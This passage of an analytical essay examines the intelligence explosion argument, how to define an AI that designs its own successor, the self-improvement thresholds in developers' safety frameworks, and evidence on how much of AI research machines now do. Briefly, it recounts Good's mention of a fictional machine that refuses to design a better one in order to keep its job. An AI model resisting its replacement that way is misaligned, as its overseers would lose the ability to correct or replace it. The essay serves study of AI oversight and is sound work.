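Calling a machine "10 per cent more intelligent" assumes a scale on which percentages are meaningful. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and he restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of intelligence. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. The test scores and perplexity figures that developers publish do not provide a suitable scale either, because nobody knows how much design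 ability a given gain in them brings.

### Gains that compound and gains that fade

If the proportionality thesis is true, a first gain of 10 per cent leads to gains of at least 10 per cent in every later generation. If it is false, the gains might shrink, as in Chalmers's example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table shows the level that machines reach in each case, as a multiple of their starting level.

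| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If the gain halves with each generation, the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent, whereas steady gains accumulate without limit. The two series look identical after one generation, and even after three the difference would be easy to miss with the tests now available.

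The computer scientist Drew McDermott used a shrinking series of this kind against Chalmers, arguing that increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one" will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his own argument rules this out, because he counts a machine as a new generation only if it improves on the last by a fixed minimum. That is correct, but McDermott can still deny that the machines will keep producing new generations in this sense, and only the proportionality thesis supports the claim that they will.

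Growth can continue without limit even when each percentage gain is smaller than the last. If the nth generation gains 10/n per cent (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on), the gains compound without limit, though doubling the starting level takes about 620 generations. The proportionality thesis is therefore stronger than unlimited growth requires, but growth this slow would not support a prediction of an explosion.

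The speed of progress depends on how long each generation takes as well as on the size of the gains. If each generation takes a year, steady gains of 10 per cent amount to ordinary exponential growth, and the hundredfold improvement takes 49 years. An explosion needs a rising growth rate, so either the gains must get larger or the generations must get shorter, and the proportionality thesis doesn't guarantee either.

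Chalmers adds shrinking generation times to the argument with what he calls a "speed explosion". Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and an infinite number of generations fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) generalises this to any process that advances in steps. There is a mathematical singularity if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even enormous gains therefore don't produce a singularity unless the generations shorten quickly enough, and tiny, dwindling gains can produce one as long as their total is still infinite.

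Chalmers expects the laws of physics to end the process eventually. On his figures, the 49th generation would have less than a millionth of a second to design, build and train its successor. Speed would have to stop doubling long before then, and after that the length of a generation would depend on how quickly someone can run experiments and make chips. The faster machines also add computing power, which is an outside input under the definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

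### Evidence from a single moment

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. He writes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance".

Thorstad objects that this evidence comes from one moment in the history of computing, while the argument needs the thesis to hold throughout a long process of self-improvement. The moment is also a favourable one, because easy discoveries remained and no resource had run short. He compares it with world population growth, which accelerated for much of the twentieth century. In 1960 a famous model projected that the population would become infinite in 2026 if this acceleration continued. The population is now a little over eight billion,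 and its growth has been slowing for decades.

He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. The example still fails when reworded in terms of design ability alone. Turing's achievements suggest that he was far better at design than an average person, but the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything themselves.

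The strongest reply, which Chalmers had already made, is that the thesis need only hold for certain kinds of system and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, which is 49 on the figures above. This makes the claim much more modest, but one favourable example is still weak evidence for 49 steps in a row.

One reader commenting on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper replied that humans must be close to the stupidest things that could design something smarter than themselves, since they have only just become able to do it. If so, there is plenty of room above the human level. Chalmers similarly says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum. Both points are plausible, but they concern how far intelligence could go, while the proportionality thesis concerns how hard each step is. Each step could be harder than the last even if intelligence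 could go far beyond the human level.

Another reader pointed to standard economic models in which growth accelerates even as new ideas become harder to find, if AI can do most kinds of work and its earnings can pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. He lists them among five reasons for doubt and asks for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. The economic models show that such an argument is possible. Whether it succeeds depends on measurements of how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research the machines can add, which a story about Turing can't provide.

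*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a weaker conclusion. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Ten generations of 10 per cent gains would multiply ability by about 2.6, which is far less than the gap between a mouse and a person but could still be dangerous if it happened in a year. This is probably the most defensible position, and Thorstad's objection is much weaker against it because the gains have to continue for only a few generations. It does require anyone who predicts an "intelligence explosion" to say how large an improvement would count as one, and over what period.

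### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Surpassing the average adult is not enough for an explosion, because it does not guarantee any useful ability to design AI. Even surpassing every human at everything is not enough, because the gains might fade, each generation might take as long as the one before, or the machines might never design better ones. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, though he thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers takes the general problem more seriously and considers motivation the most likely obstacle, whether people prevent the design work or the machines don't want to do it.

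A broad capability threshold isn't necessary either. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an earlier version of Good's argument, the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to design an even better machine, with no comparison to the cleverest human. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start from a system far below the human level overall, as long as it could design a better one, though he knew of no clear example. He also shows that the argument works for any single ability that helps to produce more of itself, and suggests programming as a candidate. A system that was very bad at negotiation could therefore start an explosion if it was good enough at building AI.

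It is uncertain how many other abilities an AI would need to do AI research. Designing a frontier model takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, and in June Anthropic found Claude well behind skilled people at this. AI research seems unlikely to require skill at retail or negotiation, but quite likely to require the ability to learn from experience. If it turned out to need nearly every human ability, a broad threshold would become necessary in practice.

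Good also expected that no machine would be really useful until it was near the "critical size" for an explosion, which would leave very little time between having no good machines and having many superb ones. He was wrong about this, since language models have been useful for years and none has designed a successor alone. A machine can therefore pass a test of general ability long before it can improve on itself. Anyone setting a capability threshold for the start of an explosion should instead test the abilities that AI research requires, and compare the machines with the teams that now do that research.

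## Deciding what counts as a machine designing its successor

The self-design threshold is based on AI research itself, so nobody has to guess which general abilities that research requires. Most published definitions require machines to do all of the work, but they differ on what the work includes, how far people may take part, what sort of successor qualifies and how much it may cost.

### Four definitions of full automation

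- Anthropic describes a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It calls this recursive self-improvement.
- Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, writes of "no-human-involved AI R&D" (research and development), meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He puts the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more.
- Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote in 2025 about "AI systems for AI R&D automation", or ASARA. These are systems that can do all the tasks involved in AI research and development.
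- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "R&D automatability" as the point when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not settle what counts as a machine designing its successor. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a hammer used to forge a better hammer.

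### Which parts of the work count

Anthropic divides building a frontier model into engineering (the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). Clark makes much the same distinction. He finds it very convincing that AI can already automate most, and perhaps all, of the engineering, but he cannot tell how much of the research it could automate.

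Machines that never choose a research goal could meet a threshold defined only as a percentage of the work. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the total. If the true figure is 5 per cent, machines could do none of it and still pass a threshold of 90 per cent.

The percentage also depends on when someone draws up the list of tasks. If AI takes over everything except setting directions, staff will spend their time on that and on new tasks, such as reviewing the code that AI writes, which has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI would then do 95 per cent of the work on the old list, but staff would be as busy as before. A usable threshold has to fix the list at a particular date and name the tasks that machines must be able to do.

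One of those tasks is having ideas, and it is not obvious how original the ideas must be. Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ones, but he thought it might not need to. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This description seems right, and it means that a definition requiring a machine to invent the next transformer would set a standard that most human research teams don't meet in most years.

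Chips are a different matter because making them takes factories and physical labour. Eth and Davidson concentrate on software. Anthropic expects that once AI can build its successors alone, the pace of progress will depend on the compute available and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods, which treats the supply of chips as external to the process. Including chip-making in the definition would move the threshold close to Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which is probably too late to be useful. Leaving chips out is reasonable as long as nobody takes "AI designs its successor" to mean that AI no longer needs anything from people.

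Every current model also learns from text that people wrote, using methods that people invented. Only new human work should count as human involvement, because if this earlier work counted too, no machine would ever cross the threshold.

### How much people may do

Somebody has to start the process, so "no human involved" cannot be literally true. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* describes a simple version of the test, in which a person says "Make a better version of yourself" and the system does the rest.

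In Anthropic's picture of a future in which AI builds its own successors, people still oversee the work and check the results. Whether the AI is then designing its successor "fully autonomously" depends on what the checking achieves. If a manager approves every training run the AI proposes, she contributes nothing to the next model's design, because without her the model would be the same and would arrive slightly sooner. If she turns down nine proposals out of ten, and the rejected ones would have made the model worse, she is supplying the research judgement, even if it takes her ten minutes a week. The number of hours people work is therefore a poor test of autonomy, and a better one is whether the successor would have been as good without them.

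An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 falls between these two cases. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Writing the rubric may be a small part of the job when a problem has a clear score, but deciding what would make a new general-purpose model better is among the hardest parts of designing one. An AI that depended on people for this would not be designing its successor alone.

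OpenAI's stated goals involve more human direction than any of the four definitions allows. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. That system would meet the stricter definitions only if its supervisors approved its choices without having to improve them.

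### What sort of successor

Clark expects an AI to train a successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a model that is not at the frontier. He distinguishes this from an AI training a frontier model, though headlines tend to merge the two. Frontier models may be harder because they cost much more and many people work extremely hard on each one. Mistakes are also far more expensive in a full training run than in training a small model.

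The phrase "its own successor" suggests a model of at least the same class as the one that built it, but it doesn't strictly require the successor to be better. So a model that reran its developer's training recipe and produced a near copy of itself would meet the definition.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to classify how systems change themselves. At the first level, a system changes its own code without necessarily performing better, as some computer viruses do. At the second, it improves its performance within a fixed method, and the gains shrink. At the third, it improves its ability to make improvements. Only the third level produces the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion needs.

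The successor has to be better at designing AI, whatever else it can do. A model that wrote better poetry but was no better at AI research would not complete the cycle of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy relies on, and they allow for AI that improves quickly at the first and slowly at the second. Such a system could cross a self-design threshold while most people noticed little change.

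R&D automatability avoids the question of what a successor is, because it compares improvements instead of models. This suits how developers work, since much of their progress comes from hundreds of small changes to data, code and training methods. But an observer can see a new model more easily than an "equivalent" set of improvements.

### Being able to do the work, and doing it

All four definitions concern what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues are the most explicit about this, noting that people might keep doing research that AI could automate, either because adoption is slow or because regulation requires it. A company that insisted on human researchers for safety reasons could cross the threshold without changing how it works.

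A machine's ability to design its successor is the better basis for a warning, since it comes before the machine does the work. But that ability is hard to establish without letting the machine try, which means handing it a very expensive training run. Evaluators will mostly have to infer the ability from smaller tasks. Waiting until machines have designed their successors gives much firmer evidence, but the date then depends on company policy and law as well as technology.

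The equal-cost condition in R&D automatability excludes machines that can do the research only at a far higher cost than people. If a research team costs $100 million a year and an AI system can match its improvements for $800 million, the work is not yet automatable in this sense. If the cost of running the system then halves every year, the work becomes automatable after three years, even though the system's capabilities have not changed. This result is sensible for anyone interested in the pace of research, but odd for someone worried about whether machines can do the work at all, since a government or a very rich company might pay the $800 million.

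### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to precautions when a model reaches a stated level of ability. These frameworks include thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. Companies have to apply the thresholds to real models, so they show how the definitions work in practice.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect in May 2026, sets the threshold for AI research at AI that can compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers of an earlier version had wondered whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, which is considerably harder because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same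 chips.

The 2025 version was closer to a definition of self-design. Its first level was for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and its second was for one that could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first level, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed that level, the company would have had to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

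Later that month Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, which it describes as voluntary. The new version requires the company to publish detailed safety goals and "Risk Reports" that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an outside review of those reports. The company says it may still pause development when the policy does not require it to.

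OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement:

- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place.
- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The other is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

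The second sign of a Critical model is easy to measure but arrives late. If "several months" means three, the field would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time OpenAI could confirm a fivefold speed-up. The first sign could come early enough, but *superhuman research scientist* is vague. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework gives no way to tell such an agent from existing systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to the documentation for GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. This second objection is fair, particularly because crossing the threshold would require a company to stop its most valuable work.

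In May, OpenAI (2026) called its *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

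OpenAI was still using the two levels in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not meet it. OpenAI also rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and released them with extra safeguards, so a Critical rating does not necessarily prevent a model's release.

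Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets separate thresholds for speed and automation. The first is AI use that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past; an earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The second is a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable total cost. This is close to R&D automatability, including the condition on cost. Crossing either threshold calls for stronger protection against theft of the model, and for a review of the safety case both before wide use inside Google and before release.

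Speed thresholds are practical because a company can look at its results without deciding who deserves the credit. But they measure a possible effect of self-design, and progress can speed up before automation is complete, while full automation may not speed it up at all. Growth in compute can also speed up progress, so a company that applies such a threshold has to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI.

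### Whether the machine must understand itself

Some writers add a condition that none of the frameworks contains. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel named one absolute prerequisite: a general AI smart enough to understand its own design. They thought an AI with human-level ability would almost automatically meet this condition, because some humans would understand the design. The condition is mostly about skill as an AI researcher, since the machine needs to understand its own design to work on it.

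Zhang and colleagues mean something more demanding. They start from a puzzle that von Neumann worked on in the 1940s, which is why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and can evolve into more complex forms. Von Neumann thought there was a critical level of complexity, below which a machine's offspring would be simpler than the machine and above which they could be more complex. He concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs two parts, a working body and a description of that body.

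Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that software can have both parts. For any computable rule f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a program into one that prints the original's code, then e prints its own code. If f turns a program into one that simulates the original and looks for changes to make, then e simulates itself and looks for changes to make. Zhang and colleagues build a program of this second kind and call its ability *introspection*. They propose it as a candidate necessary condition for complete autonomous self-improvement, in which no human takes part.

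One paper judges that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". In the studies it reviews, models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, relies on human-designed tests to tell whether a change has helped.

The theorem shows that self-examining programs can exist, but not that an AI must be one to build a better AI. Zhang and colleagues present their verdict on current models as an assessment of how those models work, not as a consequence of the theorem alone. Human researchers are the obvious counterexample to the idea that a designer must understand itself. They cannot fully explain how a frontier model's weights produce its answers, and they understand their own brains even less, yet they have built one better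 model after another by changing the training and testing the results.

An AI could design its successor without rewriting itself. For example, a thousand copies of one model in a laboratory could write training code, propose experiments and run them, while a different model scored the results. The laboratory would then train a new network, starting from random weights, to take over the copies' work. Each copy could read the code and data it needed from the laboratory's files, as a human engineer would.

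Zhang and colleagues might reply that the whole laboratory is what is being improved, and that its files are the description von Neumann asked for. That would preserve the condition but make it easy to meet, since a company could satisfy much of it by giving the agents access to the files. Full introspection seems necessary only for a system that tries to redesign itself from the inside.

Their paper does identify a more practical problem, which is how a machine can tell whether a change is an improvement. They prove that no procedure can decide this for every possible change. Human engineers face the same limit and rely on tests instead. But if people have to keep writing the machine's tests, they are still doing part of the design work, as were the people who wrote the scoring rubric in Anthropic's experiment.

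Two companies' models might design each other's successors. Taken literally, the word "own" in Anthropic's definition excludes this case, although the effect on progress could be the same. R&D automatability includes it, because that measure depends only on whether AI can make the improvements. A threshold for the whole industry should refer to AI systems collectively.

### A small model trained without help

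An imaginary case shows how much these standards differ. A developer tells an AI agent to train the best small language model it can with $10,000 of compute. The agent chooses the data, writes the code, runs trial experiments, trains the model and tests it, and nobody intervenes. The result is better than any earlier model of its size, though far weaker than the agent. Running the agent costs $2,000. Human researchers would have needed the same compute and $30,000 in salaries to do equally well.

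| Standard | Crossed? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's definition | No | The small model is not a successor to the agent |
| Clark's definition | No | It is only a proof of concept below the frontier |
| Forethought's ASARA | Not shown | One project does not cover all the tasks of AI research |
| R&D automatability | Not shown | The cost is low enough, but other improvements may be beyond the agent |
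| Anthropic's policy | Not shown | One small model says little about the overall rate of progress |
| OpenAI, High | Not shown | It depends on how much the agent helps OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not shown | Neither a superhuman researcher nor a fivefold speed-up is in evidence |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Not shown | The agent would have to be able to replace any team |
| Introspection | Not shown | The agent could do all this without examining itself |

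The agent did everything from choosing the data to testing the result, but it did not clearly cross any of the thresholds. Most of the uncertain cases are uncertain because the task was small, so a larger task would settle more of them.

Suppose the agent builds a frontier model better than itself, again without help, but takes as long as a human team would and costs ten times as much. It now meets Anthropic's definition and Clark's, but it fails the test of R&D automatability because of the cost. Since it has not sped up progress, it is also no evidence that AI has reached the speed threshold in Anthropic's policy. A laboratory where people choose every goal and AI does the rest so quickly that overall progress doubles would cross that threshold but fail Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement.

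## Measuring how much of AI research machines now do

Applying these thresholds requires knowing how much AI research machines already do, and most of the data comes from the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these disclosures as patchy and voluntary, and judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI published much more in the second half of 2026, though some of it shows little beyond how active the AI systems are.

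### Code written and agents running

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

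The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much research it does. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but they don't do programmers' jobs. An engineer who describes a change, rejects two attempts and accepts the third has done a good part of the work, but every line counts as Claude's.

Output per person is somewhat more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality. Some of the extra code is also for work that would otherwise not have been done. In April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have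 needed four years to do the same. Presumably no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

OpenAI tracks its researchers' use of agents and says that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. By October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days. Emberson reports the growth rate in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But these amounts are based on list prices, not OpenAI's costs, and they also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

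Running time has a similar weakness, because an agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the autumn figure was 5.7 per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

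### How much faster staff think they are

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which leaves out jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

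Respondents had to compare their current work with working without AI, which most of them no longer do. People are bad at this. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, in random order. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Those tools are now old, and METR has struggled to repeat the experiment. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people who gained most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but it calls its new data "only very weak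 evidence" for the size of the change. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, because they need developers who are willing to work without AI.

Company surveys also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

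When OpenAI surveyed researchers, the median of 101 respondents would trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Someone who values six colleagues with agents as highly as ten without them is implying that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below Anthropic's fourfold estimate, and it may still be too high. If a team spends much of its time waiting for chips, losing colleagues reduces its output by less than their share of the headcount. The same survey suggests that compute is the scarcer input, since the median respondent would give up only 30 per cent of it to keep the agents.

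### Benchmarks and set tasks

A benchmark fixes the task and the scoring in advance, so progress can be measured without guesswork. On SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real bugs in public software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test 15 months later.

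METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks at that rate in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. Every task in such a test has a definite answer, and somebody has already decided it is worth doing. Research requires the ability to reproduce a paper, but that ability falls far short of being able to choose which paper to write.

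Anthropic runs a test that resembles a small piece of its own research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

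The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code. But the 52-fold speed-up applies only to that code, and doesn't measure how much faster AI research, or even real training runs, would go. Its size depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and Anthropic's engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code they use for large models. A person's fourfold speed-up after one working day also doesn't show what they could reach in a month.

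Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

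All 129 moments were ones where the human had chosen badly, which favoured the models. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the human's move had been strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If those two rates held generally, more than about 68 per cent of a researcher's decisions would have to be bad for Claude's suggestions to be better more than half the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is decent evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it is not evidence that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's.

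### Whole tasks and whole projects

The tasks that researchers hand to agents in the course of their work are more realistic than any benchmark. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how often its agents finish such tasks with no human help:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
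| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

The success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to keep for themselves. The last two rows also show why any single figure for "AI research" could mislead, since the agents are three times as reliable at one part of it as at another.

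OpenAI had aimed to build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and announced it that month. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Yet a month after the announcement, agents were still failing to finish nearly two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. This is consistent with Brown's view and OpenAI's announcement, because human interns need help too, and a system meets OpenAI's definition if it sometimes completes a three-day task. A system can therefore do the work of an intern and still need a great deal of supervision. In the six months before September, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

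Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure AI's share of all the company's research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

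This index comes much closer than a count of code to measuring what a self-design threshold requires, because it covers the whole job and weights each task by human working time. Its main weakness is that Claude does the grading. If Claude overrates AI's contribution, every figure will be too high, although a constant bias could not easily explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months.

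Agents have also carried out a complete project. In the April experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the task was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of this gap, compared with the 23 per cent that two human researchers closed in about a week.

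The agents worked for 800 hours in total, though, against perhaps 80 for two people in an ordinary week. They used about $18,000 of compute, which is cheap for a research result, so the finding still matters for cost despite the unequal hours. A more serious limitation is that the agents' method scored very well on the problem as people had posed it but did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, where Anthropic needs it to work.

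### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of a research project ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. A job that took 100 days now takes 8 days for the accelerated part and 20 for the remainder, or 28 in all. The project is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

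Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work made faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

Speeding up the same part of the work has diminishing returns. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 3.6. Making that 80 per cent infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 5, whereas extending the tenfold gain to 95 per cent of the work would raise it to 6.9. These percentages must be measured as shares of the time the work took before AI. Once AI is in use, the slow part fills most of the day, and someone who looked only at current timesheets would conclude that AI had barely affected the job.

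In Anthropic's index, Claude leads 26 per cent of the work. If that share took no human time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times faster. A much larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks that people still lead with Claude's help.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asks what eight times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double output, and nobody would have a use for eight times as much code. Engineers do write that much, which suggests that extra code can partly make up for other work, for instance by letting researchers test an idea instead of arguing about it. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic model with that property, total output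 rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If Claude writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the result falls to 2. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions.

Even an accurate measure of researchers' output would not show how fast AI is progressing, because experiments also need chips. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its compute supply had also grown significantly, and it does not separate the effect of the extra compute from that of AI assistance.

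### The pace of progress itself

Measuring progress directly avoids having to add up the parts. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best available evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

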